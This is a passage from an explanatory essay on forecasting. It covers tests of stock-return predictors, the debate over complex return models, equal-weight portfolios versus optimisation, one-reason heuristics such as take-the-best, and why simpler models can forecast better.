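With a dividend yield of 4% and dividend growth of 3%, investors earn 7% a year. If the price doubles while dividends and their expected growth stay the same, the yield falls to 2% and investors can expect only 5%. A low yield should therefore predict low returns, unless dividends are about to grow faster. Researchers have made similar arguments for company earnings and book value (assets minus debts) relative to price. Other proposed predictors include inflation, the term spread (long-term minus short-term interest rates) and the amount of new shares companies issue.

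### Welch and Goyal's test

By the early 2000s most economists believed that some of these variables predicted stock returns. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested 17 of them with the same methods, using data that ran to 2005 and, for some variables, went back to 1872. In the main annual test, they waited until a variable had 20 years of data, fitted a regression and forecast the next year. They then added that year's data, refitted the regression and forecast again.

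They scored each predictor by its out-of-sample R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of the past average's squared errors)

The Fragile Families organisers used the same kind of score. For stock returns, the average covers only the years before each forecast, and a negative score means the model did worse than that average.

A predictor can fit the past well and still have a negative out-of-sample R². Suppose the premium was −6% and 10% in two years with a low dividend yield, and 4% and 16% in two years with a high one. A regression forecasts 2% after a low yield and 10% after a high one, and it explains 24% of the variation in those four years. The average over the four years is 6%. Now suppose the premium is 16% in each of the next two years, one with a low yield and one with a high yield. The regression misses by 14 and 6 points, so its squared errors add up to 232.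 The average misses by 10 points twice, for a total of 200. The out-of-sample R² is 1 − 232/200, or −16%.

The table gives some of Welch and Goyal's annual results, which they adjusted slightly for the number of parameters.

| Predictor | Fit to the whole sample | Out-of-sample R² | Out-of-sample R², 1976–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends / price | 0.5% | −2.1% | −15.1% |
| Earnings / price | 1.1% | −1.8% | −6.0% |
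| Book value / price | 3.2% | −1.7% | −29.3% |
| Business investment / capital | 6.6% | −1.8% | −18.0% |
| Net share issues / market value | 8.2% | −5.1% | −8.6% |
| Shares as a fraction of new financing | 9.2% | 2.0% | −15.3% |

Only the last predictor beat the average by a statistically significant margin, and it did so because of the oil shock of 1973–75, when the S&P 500 index fell by about 40% in a year. Many of the others also forecast best in those years, and none did well in the next three decades. A regression on nearly all the variables fitted the past better than any predictor in the table, at 13.8%, but its out-of-sample RMSE was about six percentage points a year higher than the average's.

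One apparent success depended on information from the future. A measure that compares consumption with wealth and income had an out-of-sample R² of 16.8%, but its inventors had calculated its weights from the whole sample. When Welch and Goyal used only the data available at each date, the R² fell to −4.3%.

Forecasts five years ahead were slightly more promising. In 1997 the ratio of business investment to capital predicted that stocks would earn almost no premium over safe debt from 1998 to 2002, while the past average implied a premium of more than 30%. Stocks actually lost about a fifth relative to safe debt. Welch and Goyal still hesitated to recommend this predictor because their data contained so few separate five-year periods.

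### Could a real predictor fail this test?

Campbell and Thompson (2008) defended the predictors in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*. An earlier draft, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, shows that even a genuine predictor with a stable effect is quite likely to forecast badly for a long time.

A regression can forecast worse than the past average even when its predictor has real power, because estimating the slope adds error. With n years of data, this raises the squared forecast error by roughly 1/n of the variance of returns, so the out-of-sample R² is about the true R² minus 1/n. A predictor that truly explains 5% of the variation in returns needs about 20 years of data to match the past average, and one that explains 2% needs about 50.

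Estimation error can't be the whole explanation, though. If it were the main problem, the forecasts should have improved as data accumulated. Welch and Goyal found instead that the forecasts were good early and bad later, which suggests that the relationships had changed or had never been real.

#### Restrictions from theory

As a remedy, Campbell and Thompson added two restrictions. If the estimated slope has the opposite sign from the one theory predicts, the forecaster uses the past average instead. If the model forecasts a negative premium, the forecaster uses zero, because investors wouldn't hold risky stocks if they expected to earn less from them than from safe debt.

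Welch and Goyal tried both restrictions on monthly forecasts from 18 predictors. The restrictions raised the number of predictors with a positive out-of-sample R² from three to eight. Nearly all of the improvement came from replacing negative forecasts with zero, since few slopes ever had the wrong sign. A little theory therefore improved the forecasts, much as knowing the signs of the predictors made Dawes's equal weights possible. But Welch and Goyal examined seven of the restricted models closely, and all six for which they report results since 1976 did worse than the past average in that period.

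#### What a tiny R² is worth

The best of the restricted monthly scores was only 0.30%. Campbell and Thompson argue that such numbers can still matter to an investor who puts more money into stocks when the forecast is higher. In the standard model, the fraction of wealth to hold in stocks is

forecast premium / (γσ²)

where σ² is the variance of returns and γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. Moving money in and out of stocks in this way adds about R²/γ to the average return.

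For an investor with risk aversion γ = 3, forecasts with a monthly R² of 0.5% would add 0.17% a month to average returns, or 2% a year. Judging by American returns from 1927 to 2005, an investor who always used the average premium would earn about 3.3% a year above the safe rate, and forecasting would raise that to 5.3%. About half of the gain only compensates for the extra risk, but the other half is still worth having.

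The calculation assumes the forecasts are as good as their R² implies. In Welch and Goyal's trading test, the term spread and the share-financing measure each produced a gain worth about 0.14% a month after allowing for risk. The dividend–price ratio also had a positive restricted R², but an investor who used it would have lost the equivalent of 0.10% a month. An investor using either of the two successful strategies would have borrowed to hold 150% of their wealth in stocks, the maximum allowed, more than half the time. Part of the gain came from owning more stocks in a period when stocks did well, and the gain was much smaller for a more cautious investor.

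#### Averaging the forecasts

In 2010 David Rapach, Jack Strauss and Guofu Zhou averaged the forecasts of 15 regressions, each with one predictor. The average, another example of forecast combination, beat the historical mean more consistently than the separate regressions did. Each regression forecasts the historical mean plus an adjustment for its own predictor. Averaging the 15 forecasts gives the mean plus one-fifteenth of each adjustment, so a misleading predictor adds little error.

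In the invented example, averaging the regression's forecasts with the plain average gives forecasts of 4% and 8%. The squared errors add up to 208, so the out-of-sample R² improves from −16% to −4%. But Rapach, Strauss and Zhou chose their predictors from a literature that had already examined much of the same history, so even their forecasts weren't fully out of sample. Welch and Goyal make the same objection to their own test.

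#### Dividends that don't respond

John Cochrane argued in 2008 that returns have to be predictable if dividend growth isn't. The argument refines the simple formula for the dividend yield by letting the yield change over time. It uses regressions of next year's return, and of next year's dividend growth, on today's yield (all in logarithms). To a close approximation, the two slopes must satisfy

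slope for returns = slope for dividend growth + 1 − ρφ

Here φ is the fraction of the yield's deviation from normal that remains a year later, and ρ is a constant of about 0.96. If φ is 0.94, then 1 − ρφ is about 0.10. When the yield is 10% above normal, say 4.4% instead of 4%, next year's returns will be about one percentage point higher, dividend growth will be about one point lower, or there will be some of each. In American data since the 1920s, a high yield has hardly predicted lower dividend growth, so it should have predicted higher returns.

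The equation is correct, but forecasting with it requires a stable normal dividend yield. Many companies now buy back shares instead of raising dividends, which may have lowered the normal yield permanently. If so, a forecaster who expects the yield to return to its old level will predict poor returns year after year, as forecasts based on the yield did in the 1990s. Cochrane's argument is therefore better evidence that expected returns vary than that anyone can forecast them in time to profit.

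### The newer predictors

Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, repeated the exercise with data to the end of 2021 and added 29 variables from 26 papers published after the first study. More than a third of the new variables no longer had a statistically significant fit even to past data, and half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample, which leaves at most nine or ten. The paper describes only a small number of variables as still performing reasonably well on both tests.

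With this many candidates, a few would probably have passed by luck. The researchers also included the years of data that the variables' inventors had used to discover them, which made passing easier.

### Twelve thousand parameters and twelve months

Most of these regressions fitted a straight line to one predictor, so perhaps they were too simple. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) claim to prove that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. In slides titled *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly rejects Box and Jenkins's advice to use as few parameters as possible.

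One test in "The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction" began with 15 variables, 14 from Welch and Goyal plus last month's return. A computer multiplied the variables by random weights, added them up and took the sine and cosine of the sum. It repeated this until it had 12,000 new predictors, then fitted a regression to only the latest 12 months. Infinitely many sets of 12,000 coefficients fit 12 returns perfectly, so the regression used the smallest coefficients that did. In other versions, a penalty shrank the coefficients further. A strategy that invested more in the stock market when the forecast was higher earned significantly more than its exposure to the market could explain.

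At least six papers had challenged the result by August 2025, according to the newspaper column *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (Brown, 2025). In *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance*, Fallahgoul (2025) calculated that reliable learning needs far more than 12 months of data.

#### A momentum rule in disguise

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, works out what the model does with its 12 months of data. When there are more predictors than observations, the forecast is just a weighted sum of the 12 past returns. A month gets more weight if its economic conditions resemble today's. With thousands of random features, the similarity between two months is approximately

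exp(−2d²)

where d is the distance between their values of the 15 original variables. Similarity is 0.92 at a distance of 0.2, 0.61 at 0.5 and only 0.14 at 1.

Most of the variables, such as the dividend yield, change slowly, so the past month most similar to the present is usually the latest one. The model so ends up buying more stocks after they have gone up, which investors call a momentum strategy. When the variables are volatile, every past month is less similar to the present, and the model makes smaller bets. It has only 12 months of data, so it can't find older episodes that resembled the present, as it could with decades of data.

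Nagel built a simple rule that does much the same as the 12,000-predictor model. It gives the latest month's return a weight of 12/78, the month before 11/78 and so on down to 1/78, then divides the total by the recent variance of the predictors. He compared the strategies by their information ratio, which is the average return that market exposure can't explain divided by the standard deviation of that return. The simple rule scored 0.39 and the complex model 0.26. After Nagel controlled for the simple rule, the complex model's remaining gain wasn't statistically significant.

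Nagel also changed the data to test whether the model had learned anything from them. In artificial returns that tended to reverse, so that gains followed losses, the model kept buying after rises and lost money. The model's information ratio fell only from 0.26 to 0.23 when Nagel randomly flipped the signs of changes in the predictors, which destroyed most of their information about returns.

*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an even simpler rule, the average return of the past 12 months. It compares strategies by Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of that return.

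| Strategy | 1931–74 | 1975–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Average of the past 12 months | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 12,000 predictors, no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 12,000 predictors, Kelly and colleagues' best penalty | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The complex strategies performed almost exactly like the 12-month average, and since 1975 all three have done worse than holding the market. When Guo and colleagues gave the model predictors from randomly chosen dates, about two-thirds of these versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the one with the right dates.

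Welch and Goyal's benchmark averages returns over all past years, so it is much less noisy than the 12-month average. If returns were unpredictable, the 12-month average would have a squared error about 8% larger than a 50-year average. A model that only matches the 12-month average therefore forecasts returns poorly, even if its bets on momentum once made money.

#### What remains of the claim

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the challenges have little bearing on their theory or results. In one test, which Nagel describes, they replaced the predictors with artificial ones that changed equally slowly. The strategy stopped working, which they took as evidence that the real predictors contain information. But the artificial predictors also had constant volatility, so the model could no longer adjust its bets as Nagel's rule does. Nagel's sign-flipping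 test is more convincing because it kept the changes in volatility, and in that test the strategy still worked.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a complex model. Daniel Buncic found that the advantage of larger models disappears if the researcher first averages the forecasts from many random draws of the features. Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many small models is itself a complex model. That definition is reasonable, but it would also make Rapach, Strauss and Zhou's plain average of 15 regressions complex. A model with many parameters can also be fairly simple in practice. When Guo and colleagues chose the penalty from the data, their model with 12,000 predictors was typically about as flexible as an ordinary regression with two or three parameters.

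*Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, 2026) is more favourable to complex models. It shows mathematically that models of this kind can usually beat a forecast of zero if the penalty is large enough, and that they need a larger penalty when the signal is weak. Portfolios built on this principle did better than betting on short-term reversals. But zero is a weak benchmark, because the premium has been positive on average. On the 1927–2005 figures, forecasting the long-run mean would beat forecasting zero by a monthly R² of about 0.8%.

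Nagel accepts that complex models will often beat a small model that leaves out relevant predictors. Other researchers used a similar method to choose among thousands of individual stocks, and found that it did much better with 360 months of data than with 12, which suggests that it was learning something real. M5's winners also had a lot of data from many related series. But someone forecasting the whole market has only one series, and a century of data provides only 1,200 months.

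### Did the predictors ever work?

A predictor may fail after publication because the original finding was a coincidence or because traders learned of it. If everyone knows that stocks will rise next month, people buy now, the price goes up at once and next month's gain disappears. *Algometrics* (2026) argues more generally that a test on historical data can't measure how a forecasting model will perform once people trade on it.

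The timing of the failure helps to separate these explanations. A predictor that worked only by coincidence should stop working as soon as the original sample ends, whereas traders who learn of a predictor from a journal can't weaken it before publication. In 2016 David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 published predictors of which stocks would do better than others. Compared with the original sample, returns from trading on them were 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Coincidence can account for the first fall, but the further drop suggests that traders were responding to the research.

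For the market as a whole, coincidence or a changing economy looks more likely than traders acting on published research. The ratio of book value to price forecast badly from 1975 to 2000, but the papers that proposed it as a predictor of the market appeared in 1997 and 1998. The share-financing measure dates from 2000 and had also forecast badly since the oil shock. Some traders may have used these ratios earlier, but they didn't learn of them from the published research. The momentum rule behind the 12,000-predictor model made almost all of its gains before 1980, and Nagel notes it still isn't well known.

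Traders also wouldn't necessarily eliminate a predictor that worked by trading on it. If the dividend yield is high in a recession because investors are afraid of losing their jobs, the higher expected return compensates them for holding stocks at a bad time. Most of them could know about the higher return and still not want to buy more stocks.

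## Do equal shares and one-reason rules beat optimising models?

Investors who can't forecast the whole stock market still have to decide how to divide their money among assets. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006) recount in *1/N* that Rabbi Isaac bar Aha, in about the fourth century, advised people to keep a third of their wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third at hand. In 1952, the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how to calculate the best proportions. But according to Harford, Markowitz split his pension contributions equally between stocks and bonds in the first job he took after publishing the theory.

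Equal shares resemble equal weights in regression, because the investor has to choose the assets but doesn't have to estimate anything.

### Markowitz's portfolio

Markowitz assumed that investors care only about a portfolio's average return (its mean) and its variance. The best mix of risky assets then has the highest Sharpe ratio, the measure of return relative to risk. If the assets are uncorrelated, each one's share should be proportional to

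average return above the safe rate / variance

Suppose stocks earn 6% above the safe rate with a standard deviation of 20%, and bonds earn 3% with a standard deviation of 10%. The formula gives 6/400 for stocks and 3/100 for bonds, so the investor should put a third of the money in stocks and two-thirds in bonds. This portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for equal shares. An investor who wrongly expects 8% from stocks will put 40% in them, which barely changes the Sharpe ratio.

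Small errors do much more damage when assets move together. For two assets with the same standard deviation, average returns m₁ and m₂, and correlation ρ, the best share for the first is

(m₁ − ρm₂) / [(1 − ρ)(m₁ + m₂)]

DeMiguel and colleagues give the example of two assets that both return 8% on average, with a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. But if the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the formula puts (9 − 7.92)/(0.01 × 17), or 635%, of the portfolio in that asset and −535% in the other. The investor would have to borrow the second asset and sell it to buy more of the first.

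This investor expects to earn 14.4% but will earn 8% on average, the same as with equal shares, while the standard deviation rises from 20% to 26%. A one-point mistake is quite normal, since with ten years of data the estimated gap between these two assets' returns would typically be wrong by about 0.9 points. If their correlation were only 0.5, a one-point mistake would raise the first asset's share from 50% to just 59%.

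### Fourteen models against equal shares

In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 optimising models with equal shares. They used seven datasets of monthly returns, including American industries, national stock markets and groups of stocks sorted by company size and value. They used each model to select a portfolio based on the previous five or ten years of data, held it for a month, then repeated the process with the latest month added and the oldest dropped.

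They scored the models by Sharpe ratio, turnover (the amount of trading) and certainty-equivalent return (the safe return an investor would accept in place of the risky portfolio). No model consistently beat equal shares on any of the three measures.

The 2006 draft shows how badly Markowitz's original method did. For American stock sectors, weights fitted to the whole period had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38, compared with 0.19 for equal shares. Out of sample, the method managed only 0.08. For national stock markets, the three figures were 0.21, 0.13 and −0.07, and the weight on the American market ranged from about −105,000% to +32,000%. (The first figure in each set overstates what optimisation could achieve, because it comes from weights chosen with hindsight.)

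Many of the other models were designed to limit estimation error. Some shrank the estimated returns towards a common value, and some banned negative shares. A minimum-variance portfolio is the mix with the lowest risk, calculated without using average returns. With a ban on negative shares, it had the best Sharpe ratios in the draft, but it didn't reliably beat equal shares.

#### Five centuries of data

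DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months, or five centuries, with 50. Yuan and Zhou (2024) reach similar numbers in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*. They show that with N assets and T months of data, where both are large, the method achieves roughly this fraction of the best possible Sharpe ratio:

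√[(1 − N/T) / (1 + N/(TS²))]

Here S is the best possible monthly Sharpe ratio. The table applies the formula to 25 assets, with S set at 0.144, close to the American stock market's figure.

| Months of data | Years | Fraction of the best Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 10 | 27% |
| 600 | 50 | 57% |
| 1,200 | 100 | 70% |
| 3,200 | 267 | 85% |
| 6,000 | 500 | 91% |

If equal shares achieve 85% of the best ratio, optimisation needs about 3,200 months of data to catch up with 25 assets, and twice as many, or about five centuries, with 50. If equal shares achieved only half of the best ratio, optimisation with 25 assets would need about 430 months, or 36 years. The five-century figure therefore depends on equal shares already being close to the best portfolio.

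Yuan and Zhou explain that equal shares come close to the best portfolio when one common factor, such as the overall market, drives many assets and each asset's remaining risk is unrelated to the others'. Those separate risks mostly cancel out, so equal shares behave almost like the common factor, which is the best investment in this case. In their simulations, where the best annual Sharpe ratio was 0.5, equal shares achieved 0.41 with five assets, 0.48 with 25 and 0.50 with 100.

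When Yuan and Zhou sorted the companies in the S&P 500 index into groups by size, the best portfolios in hindsight had Sharpe ratios two to three times as high as that of equal shares. So better portfolios probably exist, but investors can't easily identify them in advance.

### In defence of optimisation

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010) argued in *In Defense of Optimization* that equal shares had won because researchers gave the optimising models unrealistic forecasts. These were based on average returns over five or ten years, which are very noisy. Turkington points out in Benefits Canada's *Can We Trust Portfolio Optimization?* that stocks had just lost value over a decade, but this was no reason to expect losses in the next one.

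Kritzman and colleagues instead used average returns over much longer periods, such as 50 years, or minimised variance without forecasting returns. They built more than 50,000 portfolios from 13 datasets and found that the optimised ones usually beat equal shares out of sample.

This is a good defence of optimisation, but it doesn't justify estimating everything from recent data. Both remedies rely less on recent returns, and DeMiguel and colleagues had also found that errors in estimating average returns did much more harm than errors in estimating risks. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the remedies are enough.

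*In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) finds that even a modest ability to forecast returns makes optimisation much better than equal shares. But an investor needs evidence of that ability before relying on optimisation, and the record of stock-market predictors suggests that the ability is rare.

#### Mixing the two

*Markowitz meets Talmud* (Tu and Zhou, 2011) combines equal shares with an optimised portfolio. Optimised weights can be right on average but vary widely from sample to sample, unlike equal shares, which are fixed but usually somewhat wrong. If the optimised weights are right on average and both methods lose the same amount compared with the true best portfolio, a half-and-half mixture loses half as much.

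They tested this on simulated returns for 25 assets with ten years of data. The table gives average returns after a deduction for risk. The last three models are designed to reduce estimation error in different ways.

| Optimising model | Alone | Mixed with equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Markowitz | −81.09% | 3.84% |
| Jorion | −7.85% | 5.79% |
| Kan and Zhou | 1.61% | 5.09% |
| MacKinlay and Pástor | 1.78% | 1.86% |

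Two of the mixtures clearly beat equal shares alone, which earned 3.85%. The last mixture barely improved on its model because Tu and Zhou had no good way to estimate how much to put in the model and how much in equal shares. These simulations assume that returns always follow the same process, which helps any method that learns from the past.

#### Later comparisons

Researchers have proposed many other models that supposedly beat equal shares. Li (2016) tested 13 of them in *Sample selection bias, return moments, and the performance of optimal versus naive*. All 13 beat equal shares on a standard dataset of 25 stock portfolios sorted by size and value. Li then made 6,000 datasets from randomly chosen American stocks. No model significantly beat equal shares in more than 10% of them, and most did worse on average.

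*The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, by Gelmini and Uberti (2024), repeated the original study on six of the datasets with returns up to 2023. With ten years of data for each estimate, the older models had significantly higher Sharpe ratios than equal shares in 19 of 72 comparisons, up from five in the original. Gelmini and Uberti attribute the increase to more volatile markets in recent decades. But 12 of the 19 results came from the two datasets built from stocks sorted by size and value, the kind of data that Li found unrepresentative.

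The models won more often when Gelmini and Uberti used all past data instead of only the latest ten years, which supports Kritzman and colleagues. Still, no model won on every dataset. Most teams in the M6 competition also failed to beat an equal-weight portfolio, although they could use any method.

### Deciding on one good reason

Collins notes in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer often tells the story of Markowitz's pension. Gigerenzer and colleagues study fast-and-frugal heuristics, which are rules of thumb that use little information and calculation. They argue that people use such rules and that the rules can predict as well as more complicated models. The rules could predict this well even if people didn't use them.

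Their best-known example is take-the-best, which decides which of two things scores higher on some measure. The forecaster first ranks the available facts, called cues, by validity:

validity = correct choices / (correct choices + wrong choices)

The count includes only pairs in which the cue differs between the two. If cities with a university are larger than cities without one in 71 of 100 such pairs, the validity is 0.71. To compare two new cities, the forecaster then follows three steps:

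1. Look at the cue with the highest validity.
2. If it favours one city, choose that city and stop.
3. Otherwise, move to the next cue, and guess if none are left.

Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tried this in 1996 on German cities with more than 100,000 people. The table uses six of their nine cues to compare two invented cities.

| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | No | No |
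| Exhibition site | 0.91 | No | No |
| Football team in the top league | 0.87 | Yes | No |
| On the intercity train line | 0.78 | No | Yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | No | Yes |
| University | 0.71 | No | Yes |

The first two cues don't distinguish between the cities. The third favours A, so take-the-best chooses A and ignores the rest. An equal-weight tally would choose B by three points to one. If the cues were independent evidence, the odds would also favour B, by about four to one. But state capitals tend to have universities and good train connections, so the three cues for B partly repeat the same information.

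### Twenty contests

In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on 20 datasets, with questions such as which school had more dropouts and which fish was more fertile. They split each numerical cue at the median to make it a yes-or-no cue. They fitted each method to half the cases and tested it on the other half. The minimalist rule in the table works like take-the-best but uses the cues in random order.

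| Method | Average cues used | Correct on the fitted half | Correct on the new half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal-weight tally | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the known cases best but predicted new ones less accurately than both take-the-best and the tally. Take-the-best used less than a third of the cues, although someone first had to collect all of them to find the right order. Using that order added six percentage points of accuracy, judging by the gap between take-the-best and the minimalist rule.

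Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued in 2009 that take-the-best succeeds because it ignores how the cues overlap. Regression estimates how much knowing that a city has a university adds to the prediction once the forecaster knows that it is a state capital. With few cities, that estimate is unreliable. Take-the-best evaluates each cue separately, which can bias its choices but makes them depend less on the particular sample.

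They supported this with a variant that recalculated each cue's validity using only the pairs that earlier cues had left undecided. The variant accounted for the overlap between cues and fitted the known cases better, but it predicted new cases worse. Because it was still a one-reason rule, stopping at one reason wasn't enough to produce the advantage, which therefore came from avoiding extra estimates.

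### When one reason must be enough

Take-the-best sometimes has to make the same choice as a linear rule, which scores each option by a weighted sum of its cues. The simplest case is dominance, where option A is at least as good as option B on every cue and better on at least one. Any linear rule with positive weights will then choose A, and so will take-the-best.

The two rules also agree if each cue's weight is larger than all the later weights put together, because the later cues then can't outweigh the first cue on which two cities differ. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, a city that has only the first cue scores 8, and a city with all the others scores 7. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the same two cities would score 4 and 6, and the rules would disagree.

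A third condition, cumulative dominance, holds when A's running total of cues, counted from most to least important, never falls below B's. For instance, A might have the first and third cues while B has the second and fourth. Any positive weights that decrease in that order will favour A.

In 2013, Özgür Şimşek counted how often these conditions hold in 51 real datasets. In half of the datasets, at least one condition held for more than 90% of comparisons, or 97% when numerical cues were split at the median. This explains why discarding most of the cues often reduces accuracy so little. But it shows only that take-the-best can match a linear rule, which may itself be inaccurate. Dominance helps an equal-weight tally just as much, so it doesn't favour one-reason rules over tallying.

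### Stronger competitors

The design of the 1999 contest put regression at a disadvantage. Splitting numerical cues at the median discarded information that regression could have used. When the researchers kept the original numbers, regression tied with take-the-best. They also used ordinary regression, without the shrinkage that makes weights more reliable in small samples.

Marcus Buckmann and Şimşek ran a tougher test in 2017, using 56 datasets and comparing the heuristics with algorithms that included machine-learning methods such as random forests and support vector machines. On average, the heuristics were a few percentage points less accurate than the best algorithm, though on many datasets they were the most accurate for at least some sample sizes. That is impressive for rules a person can apply without a computer, but it doesn't support a general claim that using less information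 gives better predictions.

Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love made a more basic objection in 2018. They built a family of models that assume, with adjustable strength, that the cues can be treated separately. When the strength is zero, the model is ordinary regression. As the strength approaches infinity, the model makes the same choices as take-the-best. A second family connects regression to the equal-weight tally in a similar way.

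Models between the two extremes predicted best in all of their simulations, which included the 20 datasets from 1999. Giving uncertain information less weight was better than either trusting it fully or throwing it away. Tu and Zhou's mixtures work for the same reason. In both cases the forecaster has to choose how far to go between the extremes, and may choose badly with very little data. Take-the-best and equal shares avoid that choice, a practical advantage even though neither is likely to be the best possible method.

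### One number against Google Flu Trends

A famous comparison tested flu estimates based on a single number against estimates based on an enormous amount of data. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated the percentage of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. It used 45 search terms, which Google's engineers had chosen from 50 million common ones because they best tracked the official figures. These figures took a week or two to arrive, so a good estimate from searches would have given doctors an earlier warning.

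The system missed the start of the swine flu pandemic in 2009. Google revised it and added more search terms, but it then overestimated flu for most of 2011 to 2013. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

Konstantinos Katsikopoulos, Şimşek, Buckmann and Gigerenzer later compared Google Flu Trends' estimates with a no-change rule that uses one data point. The rule predicts that this week's percentage will equal the latest one available. From 2007 to 2015, its average absolute error was 0.20 percentage points, against 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. The rule misses every turning point at first, but its forecast adjusts as soon as a new figure arrives.

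Google Flu Trends did badly in this comparison, but its search data could still help. David Lazer and colleagues found in 2014 that combining Google's estimates with the delayed official figures gave better results than using either alone. Google's model had left out the most useful single predictor, the recent level of flu. The no-change rule also depends on doctors reporting cases, so it can't replace search data where there is no official count.

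## Why can a model that uses less predict better, and what does that show about theory?

Google Flu Trends predicted less accurately than a rule that used a single number, and results like this are common. Green and Armstrong found that in 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods had errors 27% larger on average than simple ones. They rated the methods' complexity themselves, and they wrote before machine learning won the M5 competition. The pattern still needs explaining.

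Makridakis and colleagues blame the mistaken assumptions that the model with the best fit to past data would forecast best and that old patterns would continue. Estimation error can make a well-fitting model forecast badly, and a structural break can end a pattern. Each problem favours a different kind of simple forecast.

### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose that next year's outcome is y = f + e. Here f is what someone who knew the process exactly would forecast, and e is noise that averages zero. A forecaster fits a model to a sample of past data and gets the forecast ŷ. Another sample would have given a somewhat different forecast, so let m be the average forecast over all the samples that the forecaster might have had. The error then splits into three parts:

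y − ŷ = e + (f − m) + (m − ŷ)

The next step is to square both sides and take averages. Next year's noise is unrelated to the past sample, and m − ŷ averages zero by definition, so the products of different parts average zero. This leaves

average squared error = variance of e + (f − m)² + variance of ŷ

or noise plus squared bias plus variance. Nobody can reduce the noise. Bias is what the model gets wrong on average, for example because it leaves out something relevant. Variance is the estimation error, the amount by which the forecast depends on the accidents of one sample. Leaving out a predictor usually raises the bias and lowers the variance, so it improves the forecast if the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises.

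#### A true predictor worth leaving out

Suppose an ice-cream seller's daily sales depend slightly on temperature. On a day one standard deviation warmer than average, the seller sells one more ice cream. Other influences, which nobody can predict, add a variance of 100 to daily sales. The seller already knows average sales and only has to decide whether to use temperature in the forecast.

Ignoring the temperature adds an average squared bias of 1, for a total error of 101. Estimating its effect from n days of data removes the bias but adds a variance of about 100/n. With 25 days, the added variance is about 4, so the total error is about 104.

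| Method | 25 days | 100 days | 400 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore temperature | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| Estimate its effect | 104 | 101 | 100.25 |
| Estimate its effect, then shrink it | 100.8 | 100.5 | 100.2 |

With fewer than 100 days of data, the seller should ignore the temperature rather than use the estimate as it stands, even though warm weather does raise sales. Armstrong's *Forecasting by Extrapolation* (1984) cites a similar result by Johannes Ledolter and Bovas Abraham, that unnecessary parameters raise the average squared error by 1/n, which for 25 days is the same 4%.

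The last row multiplies the estimated effect by 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, depending on the amount of data. With 25 days of data, the squared bias is 0.64 and the variance is 0.16. The seller would need to know the true effect to choose these fractions exactly, but can find roughly suitable ones by testing on held-back data.

In general, a forecaster who must either drop a predictor or use its estimated effect in full should drop it if the true effect is smaller than the standard error of the estimate. The ice-cream seller with 25 days of data should drop the predictor, because its effect is 1 and the standard error is 2. Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) gives the condition for several predictors. Leaving predictors out is more likely to improve predictions when the data are noisy, the sample is small, the true effects are weak or the predictors overlap heavily.

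These errors add up across predictors. If ten unrelated predictors each had the same effect as the temperature, ignoring them all would give an error of 110, while estimating all ten effects from 25 days of data would give an error of at least 140.

### When the long-run average shifts

The ice-cream example assumes that the future resembles the past. *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* (Clements and Hendry, 2008) argues that the worst failures in economic forecasting come from location shifts, which are structural breaks that move a series' long-run average. Most economic models estimate that average and forecast a return to it. This helps while the average stays the same, but after a shift the model keeps forecasting a return to the old level.

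Suppose a series closes half of the gap to its long-run average each year. Both the series and the average have been at 10 for 20 years, and a forecaster has a model with exactly the right numbers. In year 2, the long-run average jumps to 20, and the forecaster doesn't notice. The table gives each method's forecast for the year, leaving out noise.

| Year | Actual | Fitted model | Historical average | No change | Fitted model plus its last error |
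|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 10.2 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 13.8 | 10.6 | 17.5 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 14.4 | 10.9 | 18.8 | 19.4 |

Every method misses the jump. After that, the fitted model is 5 too low every year because it forecasts a move halfway back to 10. The no-change forecast's errors shrink from 5 to 2.5, then 1.3, then 0.6. The historical average is just as simple as the no-change forecast but does worst, so the no-change forecast's advantage after a break comes from starting at the latest value rather than from its simplicity.

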